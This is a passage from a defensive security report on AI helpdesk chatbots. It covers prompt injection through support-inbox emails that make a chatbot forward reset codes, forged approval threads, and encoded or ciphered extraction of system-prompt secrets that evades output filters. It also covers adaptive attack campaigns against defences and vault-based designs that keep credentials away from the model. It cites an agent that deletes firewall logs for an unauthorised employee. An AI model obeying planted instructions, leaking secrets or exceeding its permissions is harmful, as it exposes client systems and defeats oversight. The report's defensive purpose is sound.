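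Issuing a new code for each attempt only slows this trick when the code is short, although Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say it makes the trick futile. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. With unlimited guesses, an attacker has an even chance of success after 5,000 if the code stays the same, and after about 6,900 if it changes every time. Both numbers are 100 times larger for a six-digit code. New codes also help by filling the owner's inbox with unrequested messages. Counting failures against the account itself and locking it after a few is better protection.

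The count also has to cover every channel. Many companies have an automated phone line as well as a chatbot, and an attacker who has used up their guesses in the chat may be able to start again by phone. On some lines they can also hang up and call back. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe three checks that these lines commonly use:

- **Caller ID.** The system compares the caller's number with the one on the account, but callers can fake their number.
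- **Security questions.** The system asks for something like a billing postcode or the last four digits of a Social Security number. In one case the researchers took over an account by trying four-digit endings until one worked.
- **Emailed codes.** The caller reads back a code sent to the registered address. This can fail if the code is easy to guess or stays the same from one call to the next.

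A voice agent is a helpdesk chatbot that answers the phone. Software turns the caller's speech into text for the model and reads the reply aloud. The model usually receives only a transcript, so it can recognise the caller no better than in a text chat. Matching the caller's voice is a poor substitute for authentication, because software can now imitate a voice from a recording. If a company replaces a phone menu with a voice agent that can reset passwords but keeps the caller-ID check, a faked phone number becomes much more useful to an attacker. Sending chat and phone users through the same login check, with one shared count of failures, removes an attacker's incentive to switch channels.

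### Codes that arrive in the support inbox

An attacker can also impersonate the company. Businesses often register accounts with suppliers under their support address, so password resets and login codes for those accounts arrive in the inbox that the chatbot reads. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an attack in which the attacker first sends an email that appears to come from the supplier and tells the chatbot what to do with the next message. The attacker then requests a genuine password reset. When the code arrives, the chatbot sends it to a server the attacker controls.

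They use the social network X as their example and don't name a company that lost an account this way. It would be far worse for Tarnbrook if its RMM vendor sent login codes to the support inbox, because an attacker could plant instructions that make the chatbot pass on a code, then open the console that manages all 3,000 computers. Tarnbrook can avoid the problem without improving the model by registering supplier accounts to a mailbox the chatbot can't read and using a second factor that doesn't arrive by email.

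### What human helpdesks already got wrong

Helpdesk staff have long given access to impostors. In July 2025, Clorox sued its IT contractor Cognizant in a California court over a 2023 cyberattack. According to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, Clorox says Cognizant failed to follow the simple procedures Clorox had given it for authenticating callers.

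The Record recounts one of the calls described in the court papers. The caller asked for a new password for an employee's account with Okta, a login service. When the helpdesk worker asked them to connect to the company's VPN first, the caller said they had no password for that either. The worker allegedly reset both passwords without checking who was calling. The caller then said the second login factor wasn't working, and the worker reset that too.

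The lawsuit includes partial transcripts of three conversations, according to Carrier Management (2025). Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of helpdesk services, that it performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. In March 2026 a judge dismissed the intentional misrepresentation claim but let most of the $380 million suit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The ruling doesn't establish that Clorox's account of the calls is true.

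Clorox's own procedure also had a weakness. If its usual verification tool was unavailable, helpdesk workers were supposed to ask for the manager's name and the account username. Those answers identify an employee but don't authenticate the caller, so an attacker who had learned them might have passed. A chatbot with the same script would have the same weakness.

### What a chatbot adds

Ian Goldin, a researcher at the security firm Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to trickery. The comparison is fair, but a flaw in a chatbot is open to everyone who contacts it, whereas a caller who fools one worker may get a more suspicious colleague the next day. Once instructions for the Instagram attack were circulating on Telegram, other people could repeat it without skill at persuasion.

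An email can carry one version of its text for display and another for programs, so a support worker may see an ordinary password request while the chatbot receives different text. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also describe an attacker who wrote a fake earlier exchange into an email, including an approval from the support team. The support software displayed it as a real message from staff, and the chatbot issued a $4,200 refund. Approvals should come from a record that only staff can write to, and the person approving should see the same text the chatbot received.

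A company can take away a chatbot's power to make exceptions, which is one advantage chatbots have over people. The worker in the Clorox case could apparently reset a second factor for anyone who asked. Tarnbrook can build a reset tool that does nothing until the user has signed in or used a registered device, even if an attacker has tricked the chatbot into calling it.

Some employees really will lose their phone and forget their password on the same day, and the tool will refuse them too. Tarnbrook has to send them to a person, who could call back on a number the client firm registered earlier or ask the practice manager to confirm the request. Attackers will try the human route once the chatbot stops working for them, so that route needs checks at least as strict as the chatbot's.

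## How well instructions, classifiers and output filters stop leaks

Login checks and narrow permissions limit what an impostor can get out of Tarnbrook's tools, but they don't protect a credential that is already in the chatbot's context, such as a password in an old ticket or an API key that a developer has pasted back into the system prompt. Companies usually try to protect such a credential by giving the model rules, screening what users type or checking the model's replies. Most of these defences are quick to add, and their designers often report that they stop nearly every attack.

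### Rules, markers and priority orders

The simplest defence is a secrecy rule in the system prompt, and its wording affects how well it works. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) took 46 system prompts that the models had refused to reveal on direct request and asked for the same text in other formats. In one structured format, GPT-4.1 mini revealed at least part of the text for 96% of the prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 61%. After a reasoning model rewrote the secrecy rules to be more explicit, the figures fell to 63% for GPT-4.1 mini and 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

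*The Framing Gap* found a similar sensitivity to wording when GPT-4o read planted instructions. A rule against passing on the secret "in any form" cut the leak rate from 31.9% to zero in 120 trials. A rule that listed specific forbidden behaviours but lacked those three words had a leak rate of 48.8%. A developer cannot know in advance which phrase will prevent leaks.

A helpdesk's system prompt also has to cover tone, opening hours, refunds and other matters. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested five models with one to 20 rules at a time, and the pass rate fell towards zero as the number of rules rose. Current models can probably handle longer lists, but they are still more likely to follow a secrecy rule in a short prompt.

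Developers can wrap the user's text in markers and tell the model to treat everything inside as data. They can also repeat the security rules at the end of the prompt, or declare that the system prompt has priority 0 and the user's input priority 2. These measures all add text to the same context, and Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds.

A model's maker can instead train the model to follow the ranking. OpenAI did this with a version of GPT-5 Mini, whose score on conflicts between system and user instructions rose from 0.84 to 0.95. This kind of training can make a model refuse harmless requests, but on two tests for that problem, one score improved from 0.79 to 1.00 and the other fell from 0.91 to 0.90. The model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66. A company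 that rents its model can't do this training itself, so it depends on the maker.

### Classifiers and output filters

An input classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller language model, that reads each message before the chatbot does and blocks those that look like attacks. But a request that causes a leak may not look like an attack. Yang and colleagues tested DataSentinel, a prompt injection detector, on requests that make models reveal their system prompts, and it caught only 38.3%. DataSentinel checks whether a message has pulled the model away from its task, and a polite request for a translation often doesn't do that.

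A classifier does better when its instructions describe the attack. In *The Framing Gap*, researchers told GPT-4o mini to flag any page with an instruction to disclose, sign, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 poisoned pages and no clean ones. The researchers consider this result an upper limit because they wrote the description to fit the attacks.

An output filter checks the model's reply. The basic kind blocks any reply that contains a secret on its list. It doesn't use a language model, so an attacker can't override it with injected instructions.

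Researchers have also tried filters that estimate statistically whether a reply contains leaked text. Yang and colleagues tested one, PromptKeeper, on Llama 2. It scored 2.6 on a ten-point scale of leakage, against 5.4 to 6.1 for four kinds of added prompt wording. But the usefulness of ordinary replies dropped to 4.0 out of ten, compared with more than 7 for all four prompt wordings. Replies that leaked nothing varied more than PromptKeeper's designers had assumed, so it treated many of them as leaks, an error that would drive helpdesk users back to phoning for support.

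### The Swept AI experiment

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared most of these defences under sustained attack. They are from the University of Michigan and Swept AI, a company that sells testing and supervision of AI systems. They put three secrets into the system prompt of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. The chatbot also had a name and five ordinary instructions.

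The attacker was a second program, also running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent ten messages per round. It scored the replies, kept the five best attacks and rewrote them for the next round. It also analyzed the chatbot's refusals and tried new ideas from a library of more than 40 strategies. In Deep and colleagues' examples, the breakthroughs came from coding tasks that seemed to need the real secrets, while messages that claimed an auditor's authority scored zero.

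Deep and colleagues gave a reply 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each copied run of seven or more words from the system prompt. They counted any score above zero as a leak and treated a defence as broken at 0.90, which normally takes all three secrets in one reply. They tested nine configurations with, by their count, more than 20,000 attacks.

| Configuration | What it adds | Result |
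|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | Full disclosure at round 9 |
| Input screening | Fixed patterns for known attacks, then a classifier | Broke at round 39 |
| Secrecy rules | Orders never to reveal credentials | Broke at round 49 |
| Delimiters | Markers around the user's text | Broke at round 84 |
| Priority order | System prompt ranked above the user | Broke at round 247 |
| Repeated rules | Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | Broke at round 277 |
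| Output filter | Code that blocks replies containing text from the system prompt | No leak in 500 rounds |
| Everything combined | All of the defences above | No leak in 500 rounds |
| Everything except the output filter | All of the other defences | Minor leaks in 23 of 5,000 attacks |

Short tests made the defenses look much more effective. After 25 rounds, the chatbot with repeated rules had leaked nothing worse than a copied phrase, for a score of 0.05, but by round 277 the score was 0.95. In most campaigns, scores likewise stayed near zero for many rounds, then jumped to 0.90 or more in a single round. A company that tries 50 attacks before launch would probably miss the jump.

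The table's general pattern is more reliable than its order. Deep and colleagues report only one long campaign for each defence that broke, so the gap between 247 and 277 rounds could easily be chance. The 0.90 threshold also suits a chatbot with three secrets better than Tarnbrook's, where one leaked RMM key would be enough for an attacker.

The researchers tested the output filter three times alone and three times with all the other defenses, for 500 rounds each, and found no leaks. They give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks make 30,000. Perhaps they meant 15,000 for each configuration. Elsewhere they write that the attacker reached full disclosure in all nine configurations, which contradicts their results for the filter.

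They then removed the filter from the combined defences, and 23 of 5,000 attacks (0.5%) leaked something. The worst score was 0.10, and a single secret would have scored 0.30, so no secret came out in readable form. This weakens the case for the filter a little, because the other defences together kept all three secrets for 500 rounds, although each had failed alone within 277.

In a final test, Deep and colleagues had three commercial models each attack itself. The models had their normal safety settings and no added defence, and all three gave up every secret. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 reached full disclosure within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed 300 rounds to reach its highest score. Because Claude played both parts, it may have been a harder target or a weaker attacker. The models were given no secrecy rules, so the test shows only that models don't reliably guard a credential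 without being told to.

### What the filter's perfect score measured

The filter blocked replies that contained text from the system prompt, and the scorer looked for the same text in the replies that got through. The filter therefore blocked almost every reply that could have earned a point, so the zero was close to automatic. *The Framing Gap* describes its own zeros from a similar filter as "the definition restated".

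Both the filter and the scorer would miss a secret that leaves in another form, such as a key that is encoded or spelled out letter by letter, or a passphrase translated into French. The design also took away much of the attacking program's ability to learn. The program improved its attacks by keeping those with the highest scores, but every attack scored zero with the filter in place. An attack that extracted an encoded key would have scored the same as a complete failure.

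In *The Framing Gap*, researchers planted instructions that told GPT-4o to send out a secret, either in plain text or in one of five disguises, and ran 20 trials of each. Without a filter, 56.7% of the trials leaked the secret. A filter that searched for the exact secret stopped every plain-text leak but none of the disguised ones, so the leak rate fell only to 50.0%.

They then improved the filter so that it undid all five disguises before searching, and leaks fell to zero. But a simple letter-substitution cipher that they had not prepared for got through in all 20 trials. The experiment used only GPT-4o, an older model, and allowed a single action per trial. Sahu and colleagues found that between 3% and 63% of prompts leaked at least partly through such a cipher, depending on the model. A filter that undoes common encodings is still worth having, because an attacker must then find an encoding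 that the model can produce and the developer missed.

Deep and colleagues acknowledge under "Future Directions" that encoded and reworded secrets can evade both their filter and their scorer. They also note that they didn't test conversations of several messages, in which a model could reveal a key a few characters at a time.

*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, a 2025 study of chatbots inside companies, also explains that a filter depends on listing or recognising the sensitive content. The study describes a filter that looked for nine-digit numbers and checked them against a database of known codes. Tarnbrook can list its RMM API key, but not the administrator password that a technician typed into a ticket in March, because nobody remembers that it is there. A filter that looks for the usual format of API keys would miss many passwords, as secret scanners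 do.

A filter that blocks every reply containing a live four-digit session code will sometimes block a harmless reply because a phone number or printer model contains the same digits. Matching fragments of a long key catches a leak that arrives in pieces, but it also lets an attacker test guesses, because a blocked reply confirms that a fragment was right. Tarnbrook could show the same neutral message for every blocked reply and suspend an account after a few blocked replies.

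Google's safety filters were off in the main runs, which probably made little difference. With no other defences, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached full disclosure at round 10 with the filters on and at round 9 with them off, but nobody tested the other eight configurations with the filters on. Swept AI's commercial interest is clearer in the advice than in the data. Deep and colleagues recommend keeping sensitive AI systems away from the public until "tools like Swept AI" have verified their defences.

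### The rule of three

A defence that stops every attack in a test may still have a low leak rate. If each attack independently has a chance p of leaking a secret, all n attacks fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the highest leak rate at which the test would still have a 5% chance of showing no leaks. When n is large, this rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

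If none of 15,000 attacks caused a leak, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/15,000, or 0.02%, on the leak rate. The result is therefore compatible with a leak rate of one in 5,000, at which an attacker with 200 tries would succeed about 4% of the time. If the true number of attacks was 30,000, the bound is 0.01%.

The rule assumes that the attacks are independent, but many of these were rewrites of attacks from the round before, so 5,000 messages in one campaign may amount to a few dozen separate ideas. Counting campaigns instead would be more cautious. Six campaigns without a leak give a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%, on the chance that a campaign succeeds. At that rate, six campaigns in a row would still fail 5% of the time.

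The rule also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones. An attacker who notices the filter will ask for an encoded key, but the experiment did not reward its attacker for doing so. Testing more requests for unencoded keys would not show how often requests for encoded keys work.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who had no verification product to sell, reached a similar conclusion about model-based defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich. They designed attacks for each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero. Some attacks came from automated search and reinforcement learning, others from a competition with more than 500 human participants.

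The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Putting markers around untrusted text, or repeating the user's request after it, had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks beat both defences more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four input classifiers, including Google's Model Armor, failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. On a selected group of tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

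Unlike a stranger in Tarnbrook's chat window, these attackers had large computing budgets and a search program that could see each classifier's confidence score. Most of the tests also concerned harmful content or unwanted actions, not stolen credentials. So the 90% figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. They do show that a defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may not stop someone who studies it. Nasr and colleagues still think classifiers are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which are probably most of what a helpdesk sees.

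None of the 12 defences was ordinary code that searches replies for known secrets. The study therefore supports Deep and colleagues on rules, markers and classifiers, but provides no evidence for or against their output filter.

### The developers' own figures

Model makers now report much better results than these. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker described in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood 96.23% of the indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and warns that such percentages are not the chance of a breach in real use.

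OpenAI tests its models with the same kind of attacker that it trains them against, which favours its models. Tests by the security company Gray Swan, which allow a comparison between makers, measure how often planted instructions get a model to do something harmful within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic's system card, quoted by Schneier on Security |
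| Muse Spark | 16.5% | The same card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | The same card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | 8.5% | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, reported by iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan's tracker, reported by Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, reported by iAfrica |

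The Opus 5 card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), reports a rate of 20.0% for Sol, while OpenAI reports 27.0%. The two companies may have used different attacks or settings, so a buyer should compare models only within one publication. The newest figures come from the tracker that Gray Swan launched this month, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself.

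The attacks in OpenAI's comparison came from competitions held by April 2026, five months before Astra's release. People had written them to beat older models, so the test resembles the fixed lists that Nasr and colleagues warn about. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says attackers are getting better and now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions.

Results also depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. For Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, VentureBeat gives a success rate of 7.03% per attempt without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The Decoder's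 *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% in such scenarios.

The chance of a successful injection rises with repeated attempts, but more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Independent attempts would reach 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. A buyer can't work out the rate for repeated attempts from the single-attempt rate, and should ask for the figure at 100 attempts or more.

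### What a robust model still gains a helpdesk

A model that resists injection helps most when the attacker gets few tries. Someone who plants instructions in Tarnbrook's tickets has to file a new ticket for each attempt. At GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of 3.77% on OpenAI's indirect tests, 20 planted tickets would have a 54% chance of at least one success if each attempt were independent. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, the chance would be about 4%. Twenty strange tickets are also enough for a technician to notice.

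Robust models also prevent some leaks that an output filter misses. They are less likely to encode a key on request or to repeat a password that isn't on any blocklist. A filter on replies can't determine whether the chatbot should have run a script on the law firm's server.

If Tarnbrook runs an open model on its own servers to keep client data in-house, it should first check how well that model resists prompt injection. Gray Swan found open models generally easier to manipulate, and open-weight families had the two worst results in the table. A strong hosted model would make up for some weaknesses elsewhere in the helpdesk, but a small open model probably needs the classifier and the filter from the first day.

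A model that resists planted text may still comply with a dishonest user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported injection test. But as an agent without the extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. An employee of a client firm could ask Tarnbrook's chatbot for something harmful directly, without planting any text.

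## How to keep credentials out of the chatbot's reach

A model can't reveal a credential it never receives, however persuasive the attacker is. This protection holds even if the model disobeys its rules or a filter fails to recognise leaks. Tarnbrook should start by removing every credential from the model's context. It then has to limit the chatbot's tools, because an attacker who can't read the RMM key may still get the chatbot to use it.

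### Why the limits belong outside the model

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Developers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the field's contents separately, so that the database can't mistake one for the other. Language models have no equivalent fix because they read instructions and data as one stream of text, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

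David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" in the article, which the NCSC published in December 2025. He advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to restrict what those tools can do with ordinary code. If the worst remaining outcome is still unacceptable, the job may not suit a language model. At worst, Tarnbrook's present design lets an attacker run any script on 3,000 computers.

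Six cyber security agencies from five countries, including the NCSC, give similar advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend using AI agents, meaning models that act through tools, only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. Giving a chatbot an RMM tool with rights over 40 firms goes against this advice.

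The agencies recommend filters that detect injected instructions as a partial measure, but David C is wary of any filter that blocks known phrases, because attackers can keep rewording their instructions. Tarnbrook can follow both pieces of advice by using a filter and giving the chatbot only rights that would be safe if the filter failed.

### Clearing out the old copies

Kenney and colleagues begin their deployment plan with a list of every connection the chatbot uses, because Tarnbrook can't remove keys it has forgotten about. The list should record each connection's owner, provider, rights and expiry date, and how to replace it. Tarnbrook can then take the keys out of the system prompt, tool descriptions and setup scripts, and replace any that have ever been in the chatbot's context.

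To stop new copies of credentials from appearing, ordinary code can check chat messages and new tickets for common key formats before the model or the archive receives them. Kenney and colleagues suggest that when the check finds a key, the user should be offered a one-click way to set up the connection properly. This is sensible because people paste keys when they want something to work. The check will miss a password that looks like an ordinary word, so the chatbot should still search only articles that staff have reviewed.

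Logs can also expose credentials, so Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorisation headers (the part of a web request that usually carries the key), cookies, and any keys or signed links in web addresses. The log can keep the name of the connection, the decision to allow or refuse, and a reference number, so a technician can trace a fault without every reader of the log getting a working key.

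### How a vault uses a key for the model

For example, to get the update status of a receptionist's computer, the model writes a tool call that names the RMM connection and the computer but contains no key. The software passes this request to the vault, which checks it, adds the key, sends the request to the console and returns the answer. The key travels only between the vault and the console, so the model never receives it and cannot quote, translate or encode it.

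*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a vault of this kind for AI agents in healthcare. An audit of the existing agents found keys in start-up files, project folders and settings files that any user of the machine could read. In the new design, a small separate program runs beside each agent, holds all its keys and forwards its requests. It also limits where requests can go, how many the agent can send and how large they can be. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through this program, but only within those limits and only until someone shuts the agent down.

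A vault can also handle command-line logins. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a local program that holds the SSH key and uses it to carry out permitted actions on the server. The agent gets only a narrow right to request those actions. The researchers have built a prototype, which shows that such a program is feasible, but they have only planned its evaluation, so their work does not show how well it resists attack.

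A chatbot product may not include these protections. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that agent software still handles secrets in improvised rather than standard ways. A vault also holds many credentials in one place, which makes it a more valuable target than any single tool.

### The Corvic vault experiments

Kenney and colleagues tested the vault that their own company, Corvic AI, sells. On 27 September 2026 they ran code inside the company's closed execution environment and tried to find the credentials from there. They used two connectors (the vault's records of outside services), one for GitHub and one for FRED, an economic data service run from the domain of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They made 16 checks and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand.

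All 16 probes gave the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it contained no key. The researchers found no credential in the environment variables, in 12 common storage locations or in the request as the code could see it. They also sent requests to three public services that repeat whatever they receive, and no reply contained a key. A request to OpenAI failed because it had no login, so the vault had not sent the GitHub key there. Attempts to get a login from the cloud provider's internal address timed out.

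The FRED connector failed because the vault was configured to put the key in the authorisation header, while FRED expects it in the web address. No key leaked, and the researchers scored working connections separately from security. But because no FRED request succeeded, a vault that never sent the FRED key would have passed the same secrecy checks, so the GitHub run is better evidence. Tarnbrook should test each connection with a real request after moving its key, or the helpdesk may discover a mistake during an outage.

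The researchers list what they left out, including redirects to other addresses, theft of a key while the vault renews it, and an attacker who controls one of the permitted destinations. They also didn't check the vault's encryption or whether its audit logs were complete. The vendor's sixteen probes are decent evidence that the basic mechanism works in one set-up, but very little evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

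The table gives all eight of the risk scores that Kenney and colleagues assigned by their own judgement, out of a possible 25.

| Threat | Score without the vault | Score with the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Key sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Key found in the running program | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many rights | 20 | 15 |
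| Reuse of a long-lived key | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

Storing the key in a vault barely changes the score for a connector with too many rights, because a key with rights to change every client's computers keeps those rights in the vault. Indirect injection still scores 12 because planted text influences which action the model chooses, even if the attacker never sees the key. Kenney and colleagues say the most useful next step would be to replace the guess with a measurement by running an established injection test against a chatbot that uses a vault.

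### Whose rights a tool should use

A ticket search should sign in as the employee who is asking. Kenney and colleagues recommend doing this with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to their account without sharing their password. They report that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, also recommends running tools with the user's own rights.

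This doesn't protect an honest employee from a stranger's text, as the Jira demonstration showed. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading an email from an unknown sender, a chatbot should be able to do only what that sender may do.

When the context contains text from several people, the chatbot should do only what all of them are allowed to do. If a receptionist at one practice asks a question and the search returns a ticket from another practice, the receptionist and the ticket's author have almost no rights in common, so the chatbot should do almost nothing. Tarnbrook could write code that tracks whose text has entered the conversation and switches off tools accordingly, but it would be simpler to keep other firms' tickets out of the context,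 because then only the receptionist's rights would count.

The receptionist still has no account on the RMM console. Tarnbrook needs a separate service account on it for each client, so that a mistake at one practice can't affect the law firm. Kenney and colleagues also recommend separate identities for reading and writing. Tarnbrook would then need 80 accounts for its 40 clients, too many to manage by hand, but a vault can store their keys and change them automatically.

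### Checks in ordinary code

Service accounts limit the chatbot to one client, but they can't tell the receptionist's computer from the practice owner's. Code between the model and the vault has to do that. Before a repair runs, it should ask:

1. Does this person have a valid login session, and do they still work for the client?
2. Is this computer assigned to them?
3. Is this action on the list for their role, with only the permitted values?
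4. Have they used up their limit for the day?
5. If the action needs approval, has a technician approved this exact request?

The code should take the person's identity from the login session and the computer's owner from Tarnbrook's records, and ignore anything the model writes about either. The model can still choose a wrong action, but only a permitted one.

The checks have to run for every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support system that checks a third-party component's permissions only at start-up. After an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on the old decision and opens account functions that should have required a new check. At Tarnbrook, if a practice dismisses an employee at noon, that person shouldn't be able to keep using a chat that began in the morning.

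The agencies' guidance also has an example close to RMM. An agent that installs security updates has broad rights to change files on company devices. A dishonest employee asks it to install an update everywhere and clean up the firewall logs, and it installs the update and deletes the logs. The agent's permissions allow the deletion even though the employee isn't in the IT group that can order it. A check on each action would have refused the deletion and allowed the update if the employee had the right to request one.

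MSSP Alert's *Six AI Vulnerabilities, Three Attack Patterns, One Dangerous Service Gap* suggests that products often lack such checks. In five of six AI flaws disclosed between mid-2025 and April 2026, the system authenticated once and then read whatever it could reach. An executive at Kiteworks, a vendor in this market, wrote the commentary, so his count may favour the problem his company addresses. He distinguishes the sixth flaw, in the monitoring product Grafana, where a background process needed to read a lot of data but did not need to build web pages or contact outside servers. The attack used those extra abilities. A tool's permissions therefore have to limit its actions as well as the data it can read.

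### Where the chatbot may send things

Tarnbrook can list the addresses its chatbot may contact, such as the console and the ticket system, and block all others. The block also has to cover links and images in replies, because they can carry data out. Kenney and colleagues add that the software should refuse redirects, since a permitted address can otherwise forward the request, and perhaps the key, elsewhere.

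An allowed channel can still carry stolen data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system is allowed to send email, planted text can make it send secrets in a plausible message. Tarnbrook therefore needs to list the allowed recipients as well as the allowed servers. The chatbot should be able to write only to the signed-in employee's email address on file and to that employee's own tickets.

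The list also needs regular review. MSSP Alert reports that a five-dollar expired domain was enough to get around Salesforce's content security policy, which lists the addresses from which a web page may load content. When a supplier closes down or changes its name, its old address may stay on the list and become available for anyone to buy. Tarnbrook should remove a supplier's addresses when it stops using that supplier, and periodically check who owns the rest.

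### Session codes instead of standing passwords

If Tarnbrook used one administrator password on all 3,000 computers, a thief who got it could sign in wherever the client's network allows remote logins, until Tarnbrook changed the password. A session code can open only one computer, for 15 minutes.

| | Shared administrator password | Session code |
|---|---|---|
| Computers it opens | Up to 3,000 | 1 |
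| How long it works | Until someone changes it | 15 minutes |
| Exposure if nobody notices the theft for 30 days | 2,160,000 computer-hours | 0.25 computer-hours |

The difference in computer-hours, a factor of more than eight million, exaggerates the benefit, because a quarter of an hour is long enough to install software that keeps a way in, as the Quick Assist intruders did. An intruder who does that has access to the computer until someone notices. The realistic improvement is still large, from 3,000 computers at 40 firms to one reception-desk computer and whatever it can reach on its network.

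The code shouldn't pass through the model. Tarnbrook's support page can show it to the signed-in employee beside the chat, and the console can accept it only from a technician who has also signed in. An outsider who persuades the employee to read out the code would then also need a technician's login. More generally, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed.

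Technicians lose some convenience. They can't connect to an unattended reception computer at night, and a long repair may need several codes. Servers have no user to read out a code, so a second technician would have to approve those sessions. If the system that issues codes fails, nobody can start a session, so Tarnbrook needs an emergency login. It should keep this login offline, where neither the chatbot nor its vault can use it, and change it after each use. These limits will affect companies that do most of their maintenance overnight more than they would affect a dental practice's provider.

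### Asking a person

Some actions could do enough harm that they should need a person's approval as well as a check in code. Kenney and colleagues would require approval for deletions, bulk exports, privilege changes and changes to live systems, among others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add system resets and connections out of the network, and would hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They also insist that designers or operators decide which actions need approval. If the model decided, planted text could lead it to classify a harmful action as routine.

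Approval fails when the approver sees something other than what the agent will do. Ordinary code should build the approval screen from the exact request, including the computer, the script and its values, and then run only that request. If anything changes after approval, the software should ask again. The approver must also be someone other than the person in the chat, because the impostor in the ServiceNow case could approve his own requests.

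Suppose Tarnbrook's chatbot handles 400 requests a day. A technician who had to approve all of them would probably soon stop reading them, but could give proper attention to the ten that involve a server or more than one computer. The other 390 need limits tight enough to make approval unnecessary.

### Planning before reading

These limits restrict what a misled model can do. Another kind of design tries to stop untrusted text from choosing the chatbot's actions. The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zürich published in 2025, building on an earlier idea of Willison's.

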